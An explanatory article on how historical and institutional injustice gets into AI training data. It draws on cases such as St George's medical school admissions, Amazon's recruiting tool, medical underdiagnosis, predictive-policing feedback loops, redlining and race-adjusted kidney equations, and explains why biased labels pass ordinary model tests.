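# Detecting and correcting bias from historical and institutional injustice in AI training data

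## What it means for training data to carry injustice

Machine-learning systems learn how to treat new cases from training data, which are records of the past such as loans repaid, illnesses diagnosed and people hired. Some of the people and institutions that made these records discriminated, served one group worse than another, or watched one group more closely. A model that fits such records well will repeat the pattern, usually without anyone having asked for it. This kind of bias is hard to find and correct because records can be complete and free of clerical error and still be a poor guide to what the model's users want to know.

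### The admissions program at St George's

The problem is older than the current technology. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he did so because reading the forms took a great deal of time and he hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between assessors. This first screening mattered because only about a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

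Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until its scores matched theirs. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, British Medical Journal, 1988) reports a 90–95% correlation between the program's scores and the selection panel's gradings by 1979. (IEEE Spectrum describes this as agreement in 90 to 95% of cases, which is a different quantity, but the match was close on either reading.) From 1982 the program did all the initial selection, using information from the standard university application form. The form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

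The official inquiry found that a non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added 3 on average, on a scale where higher scores were worse. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, asked an administrator in November 1986 to enter the same application twice. Entered as a white man, the applicant scored 19 and would have got an interview; entered as a non-white woman, the applicant scored 37 and would have been rejected. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the inquiry's two figures. IEEE Spectrum gets the direction wrong when it describes the points as coming "off" the score.

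Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson report a finding of racial and sexual discrimination, and an estimate that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. The school offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

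Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias and only reflected what was already in the system. The makeup of the student body did not suggest discrimination, as about 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995) partly explains this in *Figure it out*: 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round that fills leftover places after exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Good grades were getting people in through clearing after the initial screening had rejected them.

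### The parts of a dataset

Franglen wrote the rules by hand, whereas a modern system would fit them automatically, but the same machine learning terms apply. Each past applicant is an *example*, the facts on the form are *features*, and the panel's grading is the *label*, which is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict.

St George's wanted to know who would do well in medicine, which is the *target concept*. The panel's grading was a *proxy* for it, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Surname and birthplace were also proxies, in this case for race, and a feature can be a proxy even if nobody intends it to be.

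A *base rate* is the share of a group for which some outcome is true. If 30 in every 100 women who apply would do well in medicine, the base rate for women is 30%. But if the panel approves only 18 of the 100, the base rate in the labels is 18%, and a model cannot infer the other 12 from the file alone.

Developers usually split their data into a *training set*, which they use to fit the model, and a *test set*, which they use to measure its performance on records it has not seen. Out of 1,000 records, for example, 600 might go to training, 100 to choosing between versions of the model and 300 to the final test. The test shows how well the model predicts the labels on new records. St George's ran a version of this test in 1979, when the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants, and the close match persuaded administrators that the program could replace the assessors. The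 comparison measured only how closely the program matched the assessors, whose gradings the administrators treated as *reference data*, meaning data that people take as correct and judge other things against. People dispute whether any data can fill that role without bias of its own.

### Where the bias enters

AI researchers use "bias" to mean very different things. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) analyzed the topics of 6,520 paper abstracts and found meanings ranging from a social harm to a statistical parameter that engineers tune on purpose. A more useful approach is to ask at what stage of building a system the problem starts, as Suresh and Guttag (2021) do in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*.

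Suppose a developer builds a model to detect heart attacks, and it misses more cases in women than in men. The model was trained on too few women, so it improves when she retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks. Another developer wants to hire laboratory technicians and trains a model on résumés and the ratings that human assessors gave them. The model marks women down. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the model already had plenty of ratings and the ratings themselves were biased against women.

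The heart-attack case is an example of *underrepresentation*, which Suresh and Guttag call "representation bias". A group is underrepresented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the population the model will serve, or when it has too few examples for the model to learn from. Suresh and Guttag's real-world example is ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States and 2.1% from India, and models trained on them are worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph comes from India or Pakistan.

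The hiring case is an example of *measurement bias*, in which a feature or label is a poor proxy, or a poorer one for some groups than for others. This is usually called *label bias* when the labels are at fault and differ from the target concept more, or in a different direction, for one group. The gradings at St George's had label bias, as did an American health algorithm that used past spending as its label for medical need.

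*Historical bias*, in Suresh and Guttag's strict sense, remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the harm comes from the world the data describe. Their example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and are computed from large bodies of text. In these embeddings, "nurse" sits close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men, which accurately reflects how the text uses them.

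They also put the distinction in symbols. Let *X* and *Y* be the features and outcome one would ideally know, and *X′* and *Y′* the versions actually recorded. A sampling function *s* draws people from the population, and the functions *r* and *t* turn *X* into *X′* and *Y* into *Y′*. The developer wants a model that maps *X* to *Y* but gets one that maps *X′* to *Y′*. Underrepresentation is a fault in *s* or in the choice of population. Measurement bias is a fault in *r* or *t*. Historical bias is in *X* and *Y* themselves. Collecting more data of the same kind changes only *s*, which is why it fixed the heart-attack model but not the hiring model. Changing *s* can help against historical bias only if a developer deliberately over- or undersamples so that the data no longer reflect the world as it is.

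Training data can carry injustice even when it includes everyone. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a medical school, and 300 of each would do well. The panel approves 270 of the capable men, 180 of the capable women, and nobody else. A dataset of all 2,000 applicants therefore records an approval rate of 27% for men and 18% for women. A model trained on this dataset will rate women as less promising, and it will predict the panel's decisions correctly. Adding ten more years of such decisions would make the estimated approval rates more precise without removing the bias.

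Here the labels are wrong, and better labels would solve the problem. A lender can face a worse problem even when the labels are right. Suppose employers shut one group out of good jobs for decades, and its members have lower savings today and default on loans more often as a result. A model that predicts default accurately will still turn down more of the people whose families had already lost out, and there are no wrong labels to correct. Whether to call this biased data or accurate data about an unjust world is partly a matter of taste. But wrong labels and accurate records of injustice call for different remedies, and in the lender's case somebody has to decide what the model ought to do before anyone can say what is wrong with the data.

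The meaning of "historical bias" varies. Suresh and Guttag would class the St George's gradings as measurement bias, as they do other human ratings, though they add that their categories overlap. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, treats "historical" as another name for bias that comes from the practices of institutions. That wider sense suits records of decisions better. It covers any bias that comes from injustice in the world or its institutions and would remain even with perfect sampling, including bias from both the panel and the lender.

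The remaining four sources in Suresh and Guttag's list of seven arise mostly after the data are in hand:

- *Aggregation bias* comes from using one model for groups in which the same input means different things. Their example is a general language tool that reads threats into the tweets of young people in Chicago who were quoting a local rapper.
- *Learning bias* comes from modelling choices that widen gaps in performance, such as shrinking a model until it keeps only the commonest patterns.
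- *Evaluation bias* comes from unrepresentative benchmarks. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a system could fail on them and still score well.
- *Deployment bias* comes from using a system for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a forecast of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

The central idea is older than this framework. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias into preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes; technical bias, which comes from the limits of the technology; and emergent bias, which appears once people use a system. Suresh and Guttag note that preexisting bias roughly matches their historical bias when it refers to social stereotypes in a dataset.

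### What "institutional" adds

A biased record often reflects someone's prejudice, but a rule or routine can also disadvantage a group without anyone in the institution intending it. British public inquiries were slow to recognise this. Legal Action Group's *It is vital to guard against the subtle dangers of unconscious prejudice* recalls that in the early 1980s Lord Scarman denied that Britain discriminated knowingly, as a matter of policy, but thought the charge that its public bodies had "unwittingly discriminatory" practices deserved serious consideration. In 1999 the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which examined the police response to the murder of a Black teenager, defined institutional racism as a "collective failure of an organisation" to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. The definition, which HSJ's *Sir William Macpherson's definition of institutional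 racism* reprints, covers processes as well as attitudes. Schwartz and colleagues similarly describe systemic bias in general as something that can occur without conscious prejudice, when the majority simply follows existing rules or norms.

Suresh and Guttag's framework gives an example of measurement bias that also shows how data can carry injustice. A company counts errors by its factory workers and monitors one site more strictly than the others. It finds more errors there, takes the higher count as a reason to monitor the site even more closely, and then finds still more. If most workers at that site belong to one ethnic group, a model trained on the error log will learn that the group does poor work, even if every entry is correct and no supervisor is prejudiced.

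St George's is a mixed case. Collier says that many of the staff were racist and sexist, so there was prejudice in the original gradings. But once the program was running, the discrimination no longer depended on anyone's attitude. The junior administrator who entered the forms objected to it in 1984, and his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Two years later, he was still processing applications and the program was still adding the points.

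Accounts differ on how much the rest of the school knew. Younge reports that the school claimed to have had no idea that race was in the program. According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review noticed rules about names and birthplaces, and Franglen assured the committee that these came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. If that is right, Franglen used the rules' origin in past data to defend them, when that origin should have worried the committee.

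### Three measures

The literature on fairness relies mainly on three measures of the difference between groups, which one invented example can illustrate. A program gives each applicant to a course a high or a low score, and everyone with a high score gets an interview. In this example, somebody knows for certain which applicants are able, which is unrealistic.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
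| Able applicants | 40 | 40 |
| High scores | 40 | 25 |
| Able applicants with high scores | 32 | 20 |
| Able applicants with low scores | 8 | 20 |

The *difference in selection rates* is the gap between how often each group gets the good outcome. Here 40% of men and 25% of women get an interview, a difference of 15 percentage points. Such a gap does not prove bias, because the groups' true base rates may differ, though in this example they are equal. Calculating the gap also requires knowing who applied. In the case of St George's, the commission noted that a school's share of minority students means little unless their share among applicants is also known. It recommended that the application form include a question about racial origin so that the two shares could be compared.

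The *difference in true positive rates* compares the share of truly positive people, in this case the able applicants, that the model selects from each group. The program selects 32 of the 40 able men (80%) and 20 of the 40 able women (50%). The difference is 30 points, twice the gap in selection rates.

*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The program's high scores are calibrated, since 80% of the high-scoring men (32 of 40) and 80% of the high-scoring women (20 of 25) are able. But about 13% of the low-scoring men (8 of 60) are able, compared with about 27% of the low-scoring women (20 of 75), so a low score underrates women. Someone who checked only the people who got interviews would have missed this.

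Calculating selection rates requires only the decisions and each person's group. Calculating true positive rates and calibration also requires labels. For applicants it rejected at the first screening, St George's had no labels except the gradings given by the panel or by the program that copied it.

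## How past injustice gets into the records

At St George's, injustice got into the data through unfair decisions about applicants. It can also get in without an unfair decision about the person in the record. Medical records contain less information about people who struggle to see a doctor, and the police record more offences by people who live where they patrol. Some records accurately describe the effects of an exclusion that happened generations ago. Others contain numbers that a formula has already adjusted according to race.

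### Past decisions become labels

In 2014 Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project based on the accounts of five people who knew about it. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

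By 2015 the company realised that the scores for technical jobs favoured men. The models gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and more weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's résumés.

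Dastin does not say how each résumé was labelled. The label could have recorded an interview, an offer or a later appraisal, and the outcome would probably have been similar with any of them. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that searches for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

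Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but Dastin's sources said this gave no guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. An invented example shows why. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied in the past, and managers approved 30% of the men and 20% of the women, regardless of wording. The word "executed" appears on 40% of the men's résumés and 20% of the women's. Managers therefore approved 160 of the 600 résumés with the word, or 27%, and 340 of the 1,400 without it, or 24%. The word predicts approval only because men use it more, but a model trained on these decisions will score résumés higher for including it. One such word makes little difference, but a model with 50,000 terms can combine hundreds of them to predict the applicant's sex well. Deleting "women's" removes one clue, but the preference for men remains in the labels, and the model will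 learn it through other clues.

Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people for many kinds of jobs. Nobody therefore knows how a version that worked well would have ranked women. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

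### Unequal access makes needs look smaller

A diagnosis enters a medical record only if the patient sees a clinician, the clinician orders the right test and somebody codes the result. If any of these steps fails more often for one group, that group will look healthier in the records than it is. Health spending, the label in the American algorithm mentioned earlier, understates that group's illness in the same way.

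Developers often add to the problem by counting untested patients as healthy. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory results, so untested patients are labeled negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) introduces the term "disparate censorship" for cases where one group gets fewer tests than another at the same risk. A model trained on such labels can underestimate the less-tested group's risk. If doctors use the model to decide whom to test, they will test that group even less.

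*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 97,403 older patients at UCLA's hospitals and clinics with the rates of Alzheimer's expected from long-running studies that examine people in person.

| | Expected rate | Recorded rate | Recorded as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 4.3% | 43% |
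| Black | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Latino | 14% | 4.3% | 31% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% |

Based on the expected rates, Latino patients are 1.4 times as likely as white patients to have the disease, but the records show the same rate for both groups, and a model would learn that the rates are equal. The exact shortfalls are uncertain because the expected rates come from other populations, which may differ from UCLA's patients.

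Differences in testing can also be small and run in both directions. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared paired emergency visits by Black and white patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and urgency score. At a Boston hospital, 63.0% of the white patients and 61.3% of the Black patients got a complete blood count. For blood cultures, which detect infection in the bloodstream, the figures were 10.3% and 9.5%. Troponin tests, which detect heart damage, were more common among Black patients, at 19.3% against 17.2% for white patients. A hospital in Michigan had similar gaps. Nurses might misjudge urgency by race, in which case matching on the urgency score would hide some of the bias, but the results were much the same when the researchers paired patients without it.

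Measuring what medical records miss requires testing people whether or not a doctor would have tested them. UK Biobank, a research project with about half a million volunteers, took blood from everyone who joined between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood results of 186,449 of these volunteers with their medical records. Of those whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably leave a borderline case alone. The researchers then trained models to identify people with unrecorded disease. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer such people than models trained on the blood tests.

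In the same data, doctors recognised anaemia more often in disadvantaged groups. Over five years, the proportion of volunteers in whom they recorded it was 11 percentage points higher among the most deprived than the least deprived, and 14 points higher among non-white than white volunteers. The severity of the anaemia did not explain either gap. A developer who adjusted these labels on the assumption that disadvantaged groups are always underdiagnosed would have made them worse.

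The neglected group can also be one that people don't usually think of as disadvantaged. About 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis, according to Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. For kidney disease, they found that diabetes influenced testing most, raising the odds of a urine test in any six months about tenfold. Doctors have good reason to test diabetics more, but doing so leaves more kidney disease undiagnosed in everyone else. For every 100 diagnoses that an ordinary model predicted among people without diabetes, the researchers estimated that there would have been 155 if doctors had tested these people as often as diabetics.

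Poor access to care can also distort the timing of medical records. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) separates three patterns: patients may first get care when they are already sicker, get worse faster while under care, or see a doctor less often at the same stage of illness. When the model accounted for all three in heart failure data, it identified a larger share of non-white patients as high-risk.

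### Unequal scrutiny makes offences look more frequent

A group that gets less medical attention has fewer entries in its medical records, so it looks healthier. Extra police attention adds entries to police records, which makes a group look more criminal. Tax audits work the same way, since they can find underpayment only among the people someone chose to audit.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined drug policing in Oakland, California. Two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas of the city. To estimate where people used drugs, the researchers combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

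They then fed the police data into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments, and generated predictions for each day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, but in a segregated city, location is a proxy for race. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

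The study has limits. It did not use predictions that PredPol had made for police, as noted by The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigated the company. A national survey may describe Oakland poorly, and drug dealing may be more concentrated than drug use. Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the article had simplified its language and that the data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports.

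Some police records are false or incomplete because of police misconduct. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes officers who planted evidence to meet arrest quotas and commanders in New York who went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Such practices inflate counts of minor street offences and reduce counts of serious ones. The paper examines 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing and whose police had come under official investigation or court-supervised reform for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive systems. This does not prove that the systems used the data, and secrecy about the software often made it impossible to check.

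The evidence is strongest for Chicago, where police used a list that scored people on their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. Most of the inputs came from arrests, not convictions. Civil-rights lawyers and federal investigators had found unlawful stops and other unconstitutional police conduct that disproportionately affected Black residents. When the city released the data in 2017, the list included 398,684 people, among them 56% of the city's Black men under 30. More than a third of those listed had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and almost 70% of them had a high risk score. A RAND evaluation cited by Richardson and colleagues found that people on an early version of the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form that officers fill in after a street stop. A high score therefore led to more police records about that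 person.

### Accurate records of unjust conditions

The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured home loans, which made it much easier for Americans to buy a house. But it would not insure loans in most of the city neighbourhoods where Black Americans lived. Another federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, mapped more than 200 cities and graded each neighbourhood from A to D. It coloured the D areas red, which gave *redlining* its name.

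Economists disagree about how much damage the maps did. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) compared neighbourhoods on either side of the lines and concluded that the maps reduced home ownership and house values and increased segregation for decades. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback and colleagues) found that the Federal Housing Administration was excluding these neighbourhoods before the maps existed and that its lending changed little afterwards. The dispute is about which agency did the harm and how, not about whether the government kept Black neighbourhoods out of a program that helped other families build wealth.

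Congress outlawed redlining in 1968, but its effects persist because families pass houses and savings on to their children. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the median white household had a net worth of $285,000 and the median Black household $44,900. Redlining is one of many causes of that gap, including discrimination in work and schooling.

Credit records reflect the effects of past exclusion from lending. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 borrowers lose their jobs in a bad year, wherever they live. In a district where families own their homes and have savings, 80 of those 100 keep up their payments, compared with only 30 in a district that lenders once shut out. The lender's files will show 20 defaults per 1,000 borrowers in the first district and 70 in the second, even though the borrowers were equally careful and equally likely to lose their jobs. Correcting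 errors in the files would not help, because every default really happened. Deleting race and address would not do much either, because savings and home ownership carry the same information, and lenders have good reason to ask about them.

Real credit scores fit this pattern. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring ranked a national sample of people from 0 to 100 by score. White people averaged 54.0 and Black people 25.6. Yet Black borrowers fell behind on payments somewhat more often than others with the same score, so on this measure the scores did not understate how well they would repay. A lender who tested the scores for calibration would see no sign of unfairness to Black applicants, and might lend to fewer of them if it used a more accurate model.

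### Injustice built into formulas

Some numbers in a record come from formulas that may treat groups differently. Kidney function is the best-known case. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and use it to calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. A standard equation published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, better measured kidney function at the same creatinine level. Researchers commonly attributed this to greater muscle mass, with little evidence, and the equation applied the average difference to every Black patient.

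The multiplier mattered most near the thresholds that doctors use. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when eGFR falls to 20. If two patients of the same age and sex have identical creatinine and an unadjusted eGFR of 18, the white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high. A similar thing happens, again without any laboratory error, when a developer labels everyone with a recorded eGFR below 60 as having kidney disease. At an unadjusted 55, the white patient is labeled ill, while the Black patient is recorded at 64 and labeled healthy.

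In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that leaves race out. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, tested it against direct measurements of kidney function in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). The old equation had overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black patients' by 3.6 and overestimates everyone else's by 3.9. A difference between the groups therefore remains, but Black patients' estimates are now lower, which gets them treated sooner. A lower estimate can also stop someone from donating a kidney or reduce a drug dose. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate, and Jeong and colleagues counted a volunteer's kidney function as low only if both markers showed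 it was low.

The network that runs the American transplant waiting lists banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to find the Black patients whose waiting time should have started earlier and credit them with the missing time. By mid-March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a kidney.

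Older records still contain the race-adjusted eGFR values. A Black patient's eGFR can drop on the day the laboratory changed its equation, even though the patient's kidneys have not changed. A developer who has the original creatinine values, ages and sexes can recalculate the estimates. The old estimates also led doctors not to refer some patients. Those missed referrals are harder to recover, and they appear in the record as missing diagnoses.

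Lung-function tests have used similar adjustments for race. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimates that switching to a race-neutral equation could change the diagnosis or severity rating of lung impairment for 12.5 million Americans.

### How patrol records reproduce themselves

In Suresh and Guttag's factory example, the most closely monitored site showed more errors, which led to even closer monitoring. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this kind of loop mathematically for police patrols.

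In a hypothetical city, districts A and B have the same true rate of offending. Because of past policing, the files hold 60 offences from A and 40 from B. Each day one officer patrols one district, chosen at random in proportion to the records, so the chance of going to A starts at 60%. A patrol finds an offence 10% of the time in either district, and the officer adds it to the file. Nobody records anything in the other district that day.

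On most days the officer finds nothing and the file stays the same. When a new offence does go in, the chance that it comes from A is 60%, because the officer was there 60% of the time. A's share then becomes 61/101. Otherwise it becomes 60/101. The expected share is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 60%.

The calculation works for any starting point. If A has *a* of the *n* records, its expected share after the next one is

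(*a*/*n*) × (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *a*/*n*) × *a*/(*n* + 1) = *a*/*n*.

One new record does not change the expected share, so a million new records do not change it either. Even though the officer is unprejudiced and every new entry is true, someone reading the files would never learn that the districts are the same.

That is the average over many imagined cities. In any one city, chance moves A's share of patrols around early on, and then the share settles. Ensign and colleagues show that its final value is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve for proportions, whose shape depends only on the starting records. With 60 records in A and 40 in B, about 95% of cities end up with between 50% and 69% of their patrols in A, and only about 2% end up with more patrols in B. With 600 and 400 records, nearly all would end up between 57% and 63%, so a longer biased history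 makes chance less likely to correct the error.

The loop, not the old data, prevents the correction. If the officer tossed a fair coin each morning to choose a district, new records would come equally from both. After 10,000 new records, District A's share would be about 5,060 out of 10,100, or 50.1%.

Suppose the true rates differ slightly, so that a patrol finds an offence 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to B. But Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%, because each visit to B adds slightly more to the file than a visit to A, which leads to more visits to B, and nothing counteracts this.

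However, B can take a very long time to catch up. In the same model, if the records start at 60 to 40 in A's favour, it typically takes roughly 7,000 recorded offences. Until then, A gets more of the patrols even though it has less crime. So over any realistic period, the old records can matter more than a small difference in true crime rates.

Patrols become concentrated faster when crime differs more between districts and when old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with Oakland's figures in which old records were gradually removed. The district with 57% of the estimated drug use in a pair was receiving all of the patrols within 1,000 simulated days. Lum and Isaac had found a milder form of the effect. When they assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the software sends them, PredPol's algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being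 concentrated in those places.

A department that knows where its officers went can make a simple repair. When patrols go to A 60% of the time, Ensign and colleagues would keep only 40% of the offences that officers discover there, and 60% of those they discover in B. The two effects cancel because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. New records then reflect the true rates, and in simulations both the simple model and PredPol's algorithm moved towards the right division of patrols. The repair depends on officers being equally good at finding crime in both districts, which is doubtful if they behave differently in each.

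Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because people can call the police from districts without patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally in the Oakland example, the formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier district, which is much closer to the correct 57% than sending 100% would be. The loop should therefore be worst for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug use, and weaker for burglary. But reporting is also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims seldom went to the police got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true level of crime.

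Their own simulation, of Baltimore over 300 days, compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to wherever recent crime has clustered. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was usually more accurate and, on average, produced a smaller racial gap in patrols, but its bias grew in more of the scenarios. It shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when trained on aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white neighbourhoods when trained on all recorded crime.

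In a real trial in Los Angeles, police followed the algorithm on some days and human analysts on others. Semsar and colleagues report that the researchers found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. This comparison can show whether the software is worse than the analysts, but it can't detect a bias that both share. The analysts were also working in a city whose crime records came from earlier policing.

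## Why a biased record passes the usual tests

Like the Los Angeles trial, ordinary tests of models can miss bias in the record, because developers check a model's predictions against labels from the same source as its training labels.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a course, and the record lists 400 from A and 240 from B as qualified. The record may be right, or 400 people in each group may be qualified and the assessors may have wrongly failed 160 (40%) of those in B.

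| | If the record is right | If assessors failed 40% of B's qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A, truly qualified | 400 | 400 |
| A, recorded as qualified | 400 | 400 |
| B, truly qualified | 240 | 400 |
| B, recorded as qualified | 240 | 240 |

The recorded counts are the same under both accounts, so they cannot show which is true. A model that reproduces the record exactly has a true positive rate of 100% for both groups when tested against that record. If the assessors did fail 40% of B's qualified applicants, the model's actual true positive rate for B is 60%. A held-out test set doesn't help, because the same assessors graded those applicants. The gap in selection rates, 40% against 24%, does appear in the record, but it fits either account.

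### The missing error rate

Let *f* be the share of B's truly qualified applicants whom the record lists as unqualified. For applicants with features *x*,

P(recorded positive | *x*, B) = (1 − *f*) · P(truly positive | *x*, B).

The formula assumes that assessors never pass an unqualified applicant and that they miss the same share of qualified ones at every *x*. A model fitted to the record learns the left-hand side of the formula. If 60% of applicants of a given type are qualified in both A and B, and *f* is 0.4, the model gives them a score of 60% in A but only 36% in B. Both scores match the record, so the model looks calibrated. If the college admits everyone who scores above 50%, it will take these applicants from A and reject equally able ones from B.

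Many combinations of *f* and a true base rate produce the same record. B's recorded rate of 24% fits an *f* of 0 and a true rate of 24%, an *f* of 0.2 and a true rate of 30%, or an *f* of 0.4 and a true rate of 40%. If *f* is the same for everyone in B, the record does set an upper limit on it. For example, if assessors passed 90% of the B applicants with a particular set of features, *f* can be at most 0.1. But no record of this kind can rule out an *f* of 0, so none can prove that the assessors were biased.

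The true positive rate is a better test if the assessors missed qualified people at random. The B applicants they passed are then a fair sample of all qualified B applicants, so the share of them that the model selects is a good estimate for the whole group. But in the opening example the model reproduced the record exactly, which it could do only if the features were enough to identify the qualified people the assessors had failed. Perhaps the assessors failed everyone from certain schools. The model then learns to reject applicants from those schools, and the true positive rate leaves out everyone it wrongly rejects, because the record doesn't list them as qualified.

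Finding *f* requires information from outside the record. The college could give a blind examination to 100 of the 760 B applicants whom the assessors failed. If 21 pass, about 160 of the 760 were qualified, and *f* is 160/400, or 40%. The blood tests in UK Biobank similarly identified unrecorded diabetes. Another method is to assume a base rate. If the two groups are equally qualified, *f* must be 1 − 0.24/0.40 = 40%, though people dispute when that assumption is reasonable.

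Knowing how the labels were produced is sometimes enough to measure or remove the bias. Collier measured the penalty at St George's directly by double entry, and a developer can divide the race multiplier out of old kidney results.

### Health costs as a label

The best-known case of a biased label that passed the usual tests is the American health algorithm mentioned earlier. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with patients' later costs and medical records, from a large academic hospital. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

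The hospital used the algorithm to choose people for a program that gives patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

An auditor would have seen little cause for concern on two of the three common measures. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they were selected at a higher rate. The scores were also roughly calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

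The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

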